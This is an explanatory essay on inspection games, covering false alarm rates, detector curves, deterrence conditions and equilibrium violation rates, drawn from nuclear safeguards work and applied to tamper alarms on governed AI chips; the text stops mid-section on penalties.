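# Inspection games with false alarms, and how deterrence changes the meaning of a tamper alarm

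## The players, the payoffs and the imperfect test

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee complies with a rule that the inspectee may gain by breaking. The inspector's test misses some violations and sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Whether the inspectee gains by breaking the rule depends largely on how many false alarms the inspector tolerates, because an inspector who wants very few has to miss more violations. Successful deterrence makes violations so rare that most alarms are false, even when the test is good. Both results bear on a proposal in AI governance to use AI chips with built-in controls, which an owner might try to disable.

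### From test bans to chips

The study of inspection games began with arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written at the RAND Corporation, gave an inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as tremors under a nuclear test ban or items from an assembly line under a limit on military production. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, consider this probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

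The smallest version of Dresher's game has two events and one inspection. The inspectee wants to violate once and can see whether the inspector has already used the inspection. If the inspector always saves it for the second event, the inspectee violates at the first, and if the inspector always uses it on the first, the inspectee can violate at the second without being caught. Suppose the inspectee loses as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the inspector's best strategy, which in this case is to inspect the first event with probability one third. A violation at the first event then succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three, so the average gain is one third of the gain from a success. Waiting lets the inspectee violate without being caught one time in three and gains nothing otherwise, so the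 average is the same. The inspectee therefore cannot exploit the schedule.

That game simplifies inspection by assuming that the test never errs and that whatever the inspector loses, the inspectee gains (a "zero-sum" game). Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption and let the inspector announce its strategy in advance, which later authors call inspector leadership. Test errors were added later. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the work up to about 1968 as strong on game theory and light on measurement uncertainty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons changed that, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the treaty, had to draw conclusions from measurements of nuclear material.

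The inspector's main tool was a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy, which *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) sets out. The inspector takes a plant's measured stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock measured at the end. If nothing is missing, the difference should be zero, but measurements are inexact, so even an honest plant will nearly always show some difference. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a difference counts as an alarm. With any cut-off, the inspector will sometimes accuse an honest plant and sometimes clear a dishonest one.

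The inspector's test is an ordinary hypothesis test. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the inspection game as an extension of such a test to a setting in which the inspectee can manipulate the data to conceal a violation. Quality control falls outside the subject because a faulty batch of light bulbs cannot manipulate the data.

AI chips could pose the same problem. A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that report or restrict its location or use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses mechanisms that could report how much computation a training run used, provide evidence that a chip has not moved to a country under export controls, limit how many other chips it can connect to, or stop it from operating without a valid licence. These mechanisms give some owners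 a reason to tamper, and O'Gara and colleagues regard strong anti-tamper techniques as essential, possibly against attackers with the resources of a state.

Suppose that a chip stops reporting its location, or that a sensor in its casing registers a break. The owner could have caused this by opening the casing, but so could a fall from a forklift, a worn contact or a network outage. A benign fault is damage, wear or a communication failure that looks like tampering but isn't. A tamper alarm is any test result that the inspector treats as a sign of tampering, so benign faults will set off some tamper alarms, just as measurement error sets off some false alarms in a nuclear plant. How to distinguish tampering from benign faults is an engineering question, and the model of the game uses only the error rates of the methods.

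### The payoffs

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) assigns a pair of payoffs to each possible outcome when the inspector runs the test. Both payoffs are set to zero for full compliance with no alarm.

| What happens | Inspector's payoff | Inspectee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectee complies, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| The inspectee complies, false alarm | −e | −f |
| The inspectee violates, alarm | −a | −b |
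| The inspectee violates, no alarm | −c | d |

All six letters are positive numbers, with e < a < c and f < b.

When there is a false alarm, the inspector loses e, which covers the staff time spent finding out that nothing happened and some loss of credibility. The inspectee loses f, which covers interrupted work and a period under suspicion. The inspectee loses b when the inspector catches a violation (sanctions, confiscated equipment, a damaged reputation) and gains d when a violation goes unnoticed. In the nuclear case, d might be the value to a state of the material for a bomb; for a governed chip, it might be the value of computing that the rules forbid. The inspector loses c when a violation goes unnoticed and a smaller amount, a, when it catches one.

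The inspector loses something even by catching a violator, because the inspector's first aim is to have no violations at all. Avenhaus and Zamir note that a detected diversion of nuclear material means a failure of safeguards, which is worse than the inconvenience of a false alarm. Other inspectors have other aims. A ticket inspector on a tram brings in money with every fine, and Avenhaus's model of fare checks gives the transport company a positive payoff for catching a passenger without a ticket.

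The gap between f and b depends on a follow-up inspection that the table does not show. After an alarm, the inspector makes this slower and more accurate check before imposing any penalty, so an honest inspectee who triggers an alarm loses only f. Avenhaus and Zamir explicitly assume that the truth comes out after an alarm. If the follow-up inspection also makes mistakes, honest inspectees lose more from false alarms. For example, if f = 0.1, b = 1, and one honest inspectee in ten fails the follow-up and suffers the full penalty, the average loss from a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, nearly double the original 0.1. The table therefore fits a regime with a reliable follow-up inspection, but makes a regime without one look better than it is.

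The table also leaves out the cost of inspecting. Avenhaus and Krieger defend the same omission in their models by arguing that a body like the IAEA works within a budget its member states have already agreed. A model of a company that pays for each check out of its own revenue would need a term for that cost.

The usual prediction of what the two parties will do, given these payoffs, is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither party can gain by changing only its own. Fare checks are a simple example. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if the company checked every passenger, every passenger would pay and the checks would bring in no fines. If it checked nobody, passengers would stop paying and checks would be worthwhile again. Neither extreme is an equilibrium. In equilibrium,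 the company checks passengers at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 and the fine 60, it would check one passenger in twenty, and a passenger who never bought a ticket would pay the same on average as one who always did. This is a mixed equilibrium because the passengers also randomise, sometimes paying and sometimes not.

### The test and its two errors

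A fare inspector can see whether a passenger has a ticket. The inspector of a nuclear plant or a governed chip has a reading, and the reading is noisy. Two probabilities describe how it can mislead:

- The false alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when the inspectee has complied.
- The non-detection probability, β, is the probability of no alarm when the inspectee has violated. The detection probability is 1 − β.

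Some inspections can miss a violation but cannot raise a false alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores of spent reactor fuel in which the inspector looks for broken seals on casks. If one of a hundred seals is broken and the inspector checks fifty, the chance of missing it is one half, but their model assumes that the inspector never sees a broken seal where there is none. False alarms arise with quantitative measurement, where a reading can fall in the range that a violation would produce even when there has been no violation.

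Suppose that the reading follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in units of its own standard deviation. If the inspectee complies, the readings centre on 0. If the inspectee violates, the whole curve moves up by δ standard deviations and keeps its shape. The inspector picks an alarm threshold z and raises an alarm whenever the reading exceeds it. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then

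α = 1 − Φ(z)

1 − β = Φ(δ − z)

The first line is the chance that noise alone pushes the reading past the threshold when there is no violation. The second is the chance that the reading passes the threshold when there is one. A violation raises the reading by δ, so noise needs to supply only the remaining z − δ, which has probability 1 − Φ(z − δ). This equals Φ(δ − z) because the bell curve is symmetric. In material accountancy, δ is the amount diverted divided by the standard deviation of the measured difference, so a diversion of 6 kilograms with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms gives δ = 3.

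For δ = 3, five choices of threshold give these error rates:

| Threshold z | False alarm rate α | Detection probability 1 − β | Non-detection probability β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0.088 |
| 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| 3.72 | 0.0001 | 0.236 | 0.764 |

Each row is a point on the detector curve, which gives the lowest β attainable at each α with a given test. Changing the threshold only moves the inspector along this curve. With any noisy test of this kind, the only way to avoid all false alarms is never to raise an alarm, so β = 1, and the only way to catch every violation is always to raise one, so α = 1. As α increases, β falls steeply at first and then levels off. In the table, raising the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds about 29 percentage points of detection. Raising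 it from one in twenty to one in ten adds fewer than 5, and produces 5 more false alarms for every hundred honest cases.

Only a better test shifts the curve. At a false alarm rate of 0.01, detection is 37% with δ = 2, 75% with δ = 3 and 95% with δ = 4. An inspector can raise δ by reducing the noise, for instance with a more precise instrument, or by measuring something that a violation changes more.

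But a careful inspectee will try to make δ small. Someone diverting nuclear material can take a little in each period, and someone tampering with a chip can look for the method that leaves the faintest trace. Avenhaus and Zamir deal with this by splitting their game in two. In the first part, the false alarm rate is fixed and the inspectee has already decided to violate. The inspectee picks the plan that is hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test that does best against it. This gives one value of β for each α, which together form a detector curve. The second part takes the curve as given and determines how often the inspectee violates and which false alarm rate the inspector uses. δ therefore represents the inspectee's best available method of violating. If the inspector has calibrated its test on clumsy attempts, its δ is too high and the curve overstates how well the test detects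 violations.

### What an alarm says about the case

It is easy to read a false alarm rate of 5% as meaning that 5% of alarms are false. But α is a share of the honest cases, and the inspector who has just heard an alarm wants to know something else, the probability that this case is a real violation. That probability is the predictive value of the alarm. It depends on α and β and also on the base rate q, the share of inspected cases in which a violation has occurred. Bayes' rule connects them:

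predictive value = q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α]

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are violations and raise an alarm. The bottom is the share of all cases that raise an alarm for any reason.

The predictive value of a test, meaning the share of its positive results that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate. A hypothetical clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, using a test that detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Of the 100 sick people, 90 test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct, a predictive value of about 15%. If the clinic uses the same test on 10,000 people of whom 10% have the disease, it gets 900 correct positives and 450 wrong ones, and the predictive value rises to about 67%.

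The doctor can take the disease's prevalence as given because the disease does not respond to the test. In an inspection game, however, q results from the inspectee's decision, which depends partly on the threshold the inspector chooses.

### A running example

One set of numbers will serve to make the formulas concrete:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Inspector's loss from a detected violation | 0.5 |
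| b | Inspectee's loss from a detected violation | 1 |
| c | Inspector's loss from an undetected violation | 1 |
| d | Inspectee's gain from an undetected violation | 1 |
| e | Inspector's loss from a false alarm | 0.05 |
| f | Inspectee's loss from a false alarm | 0.1 |
| δ | Shift in the reading that a violation causes, in standard deviations | 3 |

The values are illustrative, not taken from any real inspection regime, and satisfy e < a < c and f < b. The inspectee loses as much from a detected violation as it gains from an undetected one, and ten false alarms hurt it as much as one detected violation. For the inspector, one undetected violation is as bad as twenty false alarms. Setting c and d to 1 follows Avenhaus and Zamir and loses no generality, because each side's payoffs have no natural unit and only their ratios affect what it does.

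Of the seven inputs, δ is the easiest to estimate. An engineer can do so by running the test on equipment whose condition is already known, provided the trial includes the best tampering methods available. The other six are judgments about what states or companies want and fear. Avenhaus and Krieger call such quantities political parameters and concede that in many applications one can estimate them only very roughly or not at all.

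## The false alarm rate at which violating stops paying

An inspectee who weighs its options compares two averages. If it complies, the only thing that can go wrong is a false alarm, which happens with probability α and costs it f, so complying is worth −fα on average. If it violates, the inspector catches it with probability 1 − β and it loses b, or misses it with probability β and it gains d. Complying is at least as good as violating when

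−fα ≥ −b(1 − β) + dβ

The right-hand side equals −b + (b + d)β. Adding b to both sides and dividing by b + d gives

β ≤ (b − fα)/(b + d)

This is the deterrence condition, and it puts a ceiling on the share of violations that the inspector can afford to miss. Subtracting both sides from 1 turns it into a floor under the detection probability:

1 − β ≥ (d + fα)/(b + d)

### How much detection deterrence takes

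Suppose first that the inspector never raises a false alarm, as with the seals on casks of spent fuel. The floor is then d/(b + d). If the inspectee would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from a detected one, the inspector has to catch half of all violations. If the gain is nine times the loss, it has to catch 90%, and if the gain is 99 times the loss, 99%. If one seal among a hundred casks is broken, checking fifty casks deters only an inspectee whose gain is no larger than its loss. To deter one whose gain is nine times its loss, the inspector has to check ninety.

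False alarms raise the floor because fα is added to d in the numerator. An honest inspectee risks a false alarm every time the inspector tests it. Violating removes that risk, since any alarm a violator sets off is correct, and this gives the inspectee a small extra reward for violating. Each false alarm therefore makes compliance a little less attractive, even though the inspector raised it to enforce compliance.

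In the running example b and d are both 1 and f is 0.1, so the floor on the detection rate is (1 + 0.1α)/2, just over one half. In the earlier calculation for δ = 3, the inspector detects 46.4% of violations at a false alarm rate of 0.001, which is below the floor. Violating is then worth −0.464 + 0.536 = 0.072 on average and complying is worth −0.0001, so the inspectee violates. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 the inspector detects 75%, which is above the floor. Violating is then worth −0.5 and complying is worth −0.001, so the inspectee complies.

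Statisticians usually fix the false alarm rate by convention, at 0.01 or 0.05. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that an inspector should derive it from the payoffs instead, because false alarms in safeguards can have serious consequences for both sides. They add that nobody has yet applied their procedure, since it requires knowing those payoffs. In the running example, the conventional rate of 0.01 comfortably deters violation when d = 1. If d rises to 9 and nothing else changes, then at the same false alarm rate violating is worth −0.75 + 9 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the inspectee violates. A rate of 0.05 would only just deter the inspectee, since violating would then be worth about −0.12.

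### Where the detector curve meets the line

On a graph with the false alarm rate α on the horizontal axis and the non-detection probability β on the vertical axis, the boundary of the deterrence condition is a straight line. It falls from b/(b + d) at α = 0 to (b − f)/(b + d) at α = 1, which in the running example is a drop of only 0.50 to 0.45. The inspectee does at least as well by complying on or below the line, and does better by violating above it.

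The inspector can only move along the detector curve, which runs from the top left corner (no alarms) to the bottom right corner (an alarm every time). The top left corner lies above the line, and the bottom right corner lies below it because f is smaller than b, which keeps the line above zero at the right-hand edge. The curve must therefore cross the line between the two corners. The false alarm rate at the crossing is α0, the lowest rate that deters violation.

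Any false alarm rate above α0 also deters violation, but it causes more false alarms for the inspector and honest inspectees. At α0, violating and complying give the inspectee the same average payoff, so it has no reason to prefer either. Whether it then complies depends on whether the inspector has announced its rule and is bound to it. If the inspector cannot bind itself, the inspectee violates with some probability q in equilibrium.

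The curve and the line cross only once because the curve is convex, meaning that it lies below any chord, the straight line between two of its points. The inspector can achieve the error rates on a chord by choosing at random between the two thresholds at its ends. The best test at any α is at least as good as this random choice, so the curve cannot rise above the chord. For example, at δ = 3, a coin toss between thresholds with error rates (0.01, 0.250) and (0.10, 0.043) gives a false alarm rate of 0.055 and a non-detection probability of about 0.147. A single threshold with the same false alarm rate has a non-detection probability of only about 0.08.

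Avenhaus's 2004 paper mistakenly prints the second derivative of β with respect to α as negative, which would make the curve bulge upwards. The curve would then lie above the diagonal β = 1 − α between those two corners, and an inspectee who violated would set off fewer alarms than one who complied. The paper's assumption that α + β < 1, two formulas earlier, rules this out. Avenhaus and Zamir had correctly assumed a convex curve ten years before. The mistake doesn't affect the 2004 paper's conclusion about α0, since a curve that bulged upwards would also cross the line once. Convexity matters more when the inspector has not committed itself, because Avenhaus and Zamir use it there to show that the inspector has a single best false alarm rate.

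In this game, some false alarm rate always deters, because an inspector that raises an alarm every time is certain to catch a violator before it has gained anything. Avenhaus and Krieger study a game in which the inspectee's gain grows with the time until detection, so even a violator who is sure to be caught profits in the meantime. If the gain is large enough in their game, it can be that only a middle range of false alarm rates deters. If the gain is larger still, no rate deters.

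### What moves the crossing point

For normal readings α0 has a simple formula if the cost of false alarms is small enough to ignore. Write U(p) for the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so that U(0.5) = 0, U(0.9) = 1.28 and U(0.99) = 2.33. The inspector detects a violation with probability Φ(δ − z), and setting this equal to d/(b + d) gives the threshold at the crossing point:

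z0 = δ − U(d/(b + d))

α0 = 1 − Φ(z0)

In the running example, d/(b + d) is one half and U is zero, so the threshold is δ, three standard deviations above the honest average. Noise alone exceeds it with probability α0, about 0.135%. Including the false alarm cost of 0.1 changes α0 by less than one part in a thousand.

The next table gives α0 for tests of different strength and two sizes of gain, with b = 1 and f = 0.1. All figures include the loss from false alarms.

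| δ | α0 when d = 1 | Detection at α0 | α0 when d = 9 | Detection at α0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 16% | 51% | 62% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 24% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 50% | 4.3% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 0.33% | 90% |

The detection columns hardly change from row to row because the detection needed for deterrence depends on what the inspectee stands to gain and lose. The quality of the test determines how many false alarms the inspector has to accept to reach that level of detection. Out of 10,000 honest cases, an inspector facing d = 9 would flag about 430 with a test of δ = 3 and about 2,400 with a test of δ = 2.

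In the top row the test carries no information, so an alarm is a random decision to look more closely. Avenhaus and Zamir treat this as a special case of their game. In the notation used here, the crossing point is d/(b + d − f). For the tram passenger, d is 3 (the fare), b is 57 (the fine less the fare) and f is 0, so the crossing point is 3/60, or one in twenty, as before.

Raising the gain d lowers the whole line, and the crossing point moves to the right along the curve. It moves far because the curve is nearly flat there. With δ = 3, going from d = 1 to d = 9 multiplies α0 by about 32. A gain of 99 would raise α0 to roughly 25%, so about one honest case in four would set off an alarm.

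Lowering the penalty b has much the same effect as raising d, because the height of the line depends mainly on the ratio of d to b. In the running example, halving the penalty to 0.5 raises α0 from 0.135% to about 0.51%, and doubling it to 2 lowers α0 to about 0.03%. If an inspectee has d = 9, the inspector could bring α0 back to 0.135% by raising the penalty from 1 to 9, without changing the test.

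Avenhaus and Zamir calculated how the penalty affects both error rates for a plant with two accounting periods, in a version of their game that also gives slight weight to early detection. They set the gain from an undetected diversion at 1 and assumed that an alarm harms an honest operator as much as a guilty one. With a penalty of 0.4, the equilibrium false alarm rate was 50% and the inspector detected 86% of diversions. With a penalty of 2, the false alarm rate was 8% and the detection rate 39%. With a penalty of 6, they were 1.7% and 16%. The inspector needs less detection when the penalty is heavier, and can therefore reduce false alarms.

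Weakening the detector by lowering δ lifts the curve away from the bottom left corner but doesn't move the line. α0 changes fastest here. With d = 9, a drop from δ = 3 to δ = 2 raises it from 4.3% to 24%. A test with δ = 2 can still deter, but only if the inspector is willing to do follow-up inspections on nearly one in four honest inspectees.

Making false alarms costlier (raising f) tilts the line down towards the right. The tilt hardly matters if the crossing point lies far to the left. With δ = 3 and d = 9, raising f from 0 to 0.9 moves α0 only from 4.3% to 4.5%, but with δ = 2 the same change moves it from about 23.6% to 29%. The inspector then has to raise more false alarms to make up for the way they weaken the incentive to comply. Regimes with weak tests therefore most need a quick and accurate follow-up inspection, which keeps f small.

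All of this assumes one inspectee with one set of payoffs. An authority that requires 90% detection, for example, implicitly makes a judgment about payoffs, because 90% is the right floor for an inspectee whose gain is nine times its loss. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that for a single state, choosing a detection probability is equivalent to choosing the payoffs. One number cannot be the right floor for several states whose incentives differ, but IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

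An inspector that must use one threshold for everybody can still deter everybody by setting it for the inspectee with the highest ratio of gain to loss, but all the others then face more false alarms than are needed to deter them. In the table, a population containing both kinds of inspectee would need a false alarm rate of 4.3% at δ = 3, although 0.135% would be enough to deter those with d = 1.

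### When the inspectee chooses how to violate

The detector curve represents the inspectee's best way of violating, which the inspector has to work out. For each false alarm rate, Avenhaus and Zamir find it with a separate game, which they call an auxiliary game.

Once the inspectee has decided to violate, its average payoff is −b + (b + d)β, which rises with β. The inspector's is −a − (c − a)β, which falls with β because an undetected violation is worse for it than a detected one. The losses from false alarms, e and f, don't appear in either payoff because an alarm can no longer be false. The inspectee therefore wants β high and the inspector wants it low, which makes the auxiliary game a zero-sum game over β, even though the full game isn't zero-sum.

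For a given α, the inspector picks any test whose false alarm rate is at most α, and the inspectee picks a violation plan. In material accountancy, the plan is a list of amounts to take in each period that add up to the amount the inspectee needs. The inspector's payoff is the probability of detection. The value of this game, which is the detection probability when both sides play optimally, is 1 − β(α).

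Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in their verification textbook *Compliance Quantified*, describe "guaranteed probability of detection" as a basic concept. The value of the auxiliary game is such a guarantee, because the inspector achieves at least that probability whatever plan the inspectee adopts. Much of the book relies on zero-sum games, and a late chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, examines whether they are justified when both sides want to avoid false alarms and nearly all inspectees comply. Splitting the game in two resolves this concern, because the payoffs determine which α the inspector should use, and the zero-sum game determines the best test at that α without any knowledge of the payoffs. Engineers can therefore work on the test before diplomats agree on penalties.

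### The best test for normal readings

Avenhaus solved the auxiliary game in 1986 for readings that follow a normal distribution, and Avenhaus and Zamir restate his result. The argument starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one that detects violations most often raises an alarm when the readings are sufficiently more probable under a violation than under compliance.

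Suppose that there are n readings, one for each period, and write x for the list of readings, m for the list of amounts taken and Σ for the matrix of variances and covariances of the measurement errors. If the inspector knew the plan m, the lemma would tell it to give each reading a weight, the weights being Σ⁻¹m, and to raise an alarm when the weighted total was too high. Its detection probability would be

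1 − β = Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − U(1 − α))

The inspectee wants this to be low, so it makes m′Σ⁻¹m as small as it can while still taking the full amount it needs. Measure the material in units of that amount, so that the entries of m add up to 1, and write 1 in bold for a list of n ones. The minimum is at

m = Σ**1** / (**1**′Σ**1**)

The denominator is the variance of the sum of all the readings. Against this plan the weights Σ⁻¹m are all equal, so the inspector's best test simply adds up the readings and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. Its detection probability is

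1 − β = Φ(1/√(**1**′Σ**1**) − U(1 − α))

This has the same form as the formula for a single reading, with δ equal to the total amount taken divided by the standard deviation of the sum.

Neither side can improve on this. If the inspectee uses the plan above, then by the lemma no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more. If the inspector uses the sum, the inspectee gains nothing by changing its plan, because the sum rises by the same total however the inspectee divides that total between periods. The inspector could therefore publish its test without helping the inspectee.

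In material accountancy, the sum is the balance for the whole span, calculated as though nobody had measured the stock in between. The stock measured at the end of one period is also the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the sum. If only the total matters, and not the date of detection, stocktaking in the middle adds nothing to the inspector's chance of catching a diversion.

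The sum is the best test when a violation raises the readings without changing their spread. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which a violation changes both the mean and the spread. Honest readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and readings after a violation have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An inspector might still raise an alarm only for high readings, but the Neyman–Pearson test also raises one for very low readings, because these are far more common when the spread has doubled. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the simple threshold detects about 37% of violations and the Neyman–Pearson test about 40%. Above a false alarm rate of about 84%, the simple threshold detects fewer violations than raising alarms at random at the same rate. Tampering that made a sensor erratic could produce readings like these, and an inspector watching only for high values would then detect fewer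 violations than the sensor allows at the same false alarm rate.

### Why the average over known violations is the wrong number

Suppose that an operator needs 6 kilograms and that the inspector takes four readings, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 kilogram. The sum of the readings has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, so δ is 3. An inspector who expects thefts to be abrupt might prefer to look at the largest of the four readings. Here is how often each test detects the diversion, with the overall false alarm rate set at 1% for both:

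| Alarm rule | 6 kg taken in one period | 1.5 kg taken in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reading exceeds 2.81 kg | 99.9% | 33% |
| Sum of readings exceeds 4.65 kg | 75% | 75% |

A trial on staged diversions can make the first rule seem to deter when it does not. Suppose the inspector stages ten diversions, nine abrupt and one spread out. The rule's expected detection rate is about 93%, well above the roughly 50% that the deterrence condition requires with b = d = 1. But the inspectee can choose to spread the diversion, and the inspector then catches it one time in three. Violating is then worth −0.33 + 0.67 = 0.34, while complying is worth almost exactly zero, so the inspectee violates. The second rule deters, although its expected detection rate in the same trial would be only 75%.

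The average gives the wrong result because it weights each kind of violation by how often it occurred in the trial or in past cases, but the inspectee will choose the kind that serves it best. Deterrence requires the condition to hold for every plan open to the inspectee. If all plans bring the same gain and the same penalty, this is true exactly when the condition holds for the plan with the highest β, so the detector curve has to use the least visible violation.

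Past cases are also a poor guide because the inspector's records consist largely of violations it detected, which tend to be the more visible ones. An estimate of β from those records will be too low even if nobody has changed their methods.

The assumption that all plans bring the same gain suits nuclear material fairly well. Avenhaus and Zamir justify it by arguing that the operator has no use for less than a critical mass and gains nothing from more. Elsewhere, a method that is harder to detect may also be worth less, so the inspector has to check the deterrence condition separately for each method, using that method's own gain. For example, one way of tampering with a governed chip might remove all its restrictions, bring a gain of 9 and go undetected 20% of the time, while another removes only some of them, brings a gain of 1 and goes undetected 40% of the time. With b = 1, the first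 is worth −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 to the owner and the second is worth −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The owner gains from the method that is easier to detect, so an inspector who checked only the other one would wrongly conclude that the test deterred tampering.

In material accountancy the inspector can describe every plan in advance, because a plan is a list of amounts with a fixed total, but nobody can list every way of tampering with a chip. A β measured on known attacks is therefore at best a lower bound on the β that belongs in the deterrence condition, and a small error in δ can undo deterrence. Suppose an inspector has found δ = 3 for every attack it knows and sets its threshold at three standard deviations, which gives the running example's false alarm rate of 0.135%. If the owner finds an attack with δ = 2, the inspector catches it 16% of the time instead of 50%, and violating is worth about 0.68 to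 the owner. To deter that owner, the inspector would have had to accept a false alarm rate of 2.3%, about seventeen times as high.

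## What happens when the inspector cannot bind itself

An inspector can announce the false alarm rate that just deters violation, but it may later prefer a different one. If it keeps to the announced rate and every inspectee complies, every alarm is false and lowers the inspector's payoff by e, so it would do better never to raise one. But if it never raises an alarm, any violation goes undetected, and an inspectee gets d by violating and nothing by complying. Full compliance therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

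Constant violation cannot be an equilibrium either. If the inspectee always violated, the inspector would always raise an alarm, because it loses a when it detects a violation and the larger amount c when it misses one. The inspectee would then lose b by violating but only f by complying, so it would comply. Avenhaus and Zamir conclude that in any equilibrium of this game the inspectee violates with a probability q strictly between 0 and 1. The size of q depends on what the inspector is free to change.

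### An inspector that can only test or not test

Suppose that the threshold is fixed, perhaps by a treaty or a laboratory protocol, and that the inspector decides only whether to use the test. Avenhaus solves this game, called the fixed-test game here. Testing an inspectee that has complied costs the inspector eα on average. Testing one that has violated turns an undetected violation into a detected one with probability 1 − β, which saves the inspector c − a. The two effects balance when

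(1 − q)eα = q(c − a)(1 − β)

If violations were more common than this, the inspector would always test, and if they were rarer it would never test. In equilibrium, then, the odds of violation, meaning the probability of violating divided by the probability of complying, are

q/(1 − q) = eα/[(c − a)(1 − β)]

In the running example with a false alarm rate of 0.01, the test detects 75% of violations. The odds of a violation are 0.05 × 0.01/(0.5 × 0.75), or about 0.0013, so the inspectee violates about 0.13% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 0.05, the inspectee violates about 0.55% of the time, because the test raises five times as many false alarms and detects only a little more.

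The inspector also randomises. It tests just often enough to make violating and complying equally good for the inspectee, which happens when the probability of testing is

d/[(b + d)(1 − β) − fα]

In the running example this is about two thirds. If the test made no errors, it would be d/(b + d), the same fraction as in the tram example.

This equilibrium exists only if using the test every time would deter violation. Otherwise, the inspectee always violates and the inspector always tests. With d = 9 and b = 1, for instance, a test that detects 75% of violations is too weak to deter violation, so q is 100%.

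In Avenhaus's 2004 paper, q stands for the probability of legal behaviour in the payoff table but the probability of illegal behaviour in the equilibrium formula. A reader who applied the table's definition to the formula would wrongly conclude that the inspectee in the running example violates 99.87% of the time.

### An inspector that chooses its threshold

Many inspectors can choose how suspicious a reading must be before they act on it. In Avenhaus and Zamir's threshold game, the inspector always tests and can choose any false alarm rate α. Since q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the inspectee must be indifferent between violating and complying, so the equilibrium false alarm rate is α0, the crossing point found earlier.

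The inspector must also have no reason to move away from α0. Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more violators and accuses a few more honest inspectees. The ratio of the extra detection to the extra false alarms is the steepness of the detector curve at that point. It is also the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times more probable a reading exactly at the threshold is under a violation than under compliance. For normal readings it equals

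exp(δz − δ²/2)

The inspector is content with its threshold when the extra detection, weighted by q(c − a), just balances the extra false alarms, weighted by (1 − q)e. This gives

q/(1 − q) = [e/(c − a)] / (likelihood ratio at the threshold)

In the running example the threshold is 3 and δ is 3, so the likelihood ratio is exp(4.5), or about 90. Since e/(c − a) is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, the odds of violation are 0.1/90, which makes q about 0.11%.

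The same condition also gives a rule for acting on evidence. The inspector raises an alarm when the odds of a violation, given the reading, are above e/(c − a), and lets the case go when they are below it. In the running example, this cutoff is one to ten. The odds after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio, and in equilibrium they always equal the cutoff when the reading is exactly at the threshold.

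If the inspector believed that violations were half as common as they are, it would raise its threshold from 3 to about 3.23, detection would fall from 50% to about 41%, and violating would be worthwhile. If it believed they were twice as common, it would lower the threshold to about 2.77 and detect about 59% of violations, and nobody would want to violate. Neither belief could last. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that the equilibrium values of α and q are unique.

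The inspector's dislike of false alarms keeps q above zero. The odds of violation are proportional to e in both games, so an inspector that minded false alarms half as much would face about half as many violations. A weaker test also raises q. If δ falls from 3 to 2, the likelihood ratio at α0 falls from about 90 to about 7.4 and q rises to about 1.3%.

The probability q can be read as the share of inspectees whose circumstances happen to favour violating, or as the inspector's uncertainty about a single inspectee. Neither reading requires a government or a company to decide whether to break a treaty or a licence by drawing a random number, which few people would accept. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, use an argument that goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi. Each party has small private reasons, unknown to the other, that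 make one action slightly better for it. It therefore chooses without randomising, but its opponent can only assign probabilities to the choice. When the private reasons are small, those probabilities are close to the ones in the mixed equilibrium.

### Whether a heavier penalty reduces violations

The formula for q in the fixed-test game contains neither the penalty b nor the gain d. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this property famous with a game between drivers and the police. Drivers prefer to speed only when no police are about. The police prefer to enforce the limit only when drivers break it, because enforcement takes effort.

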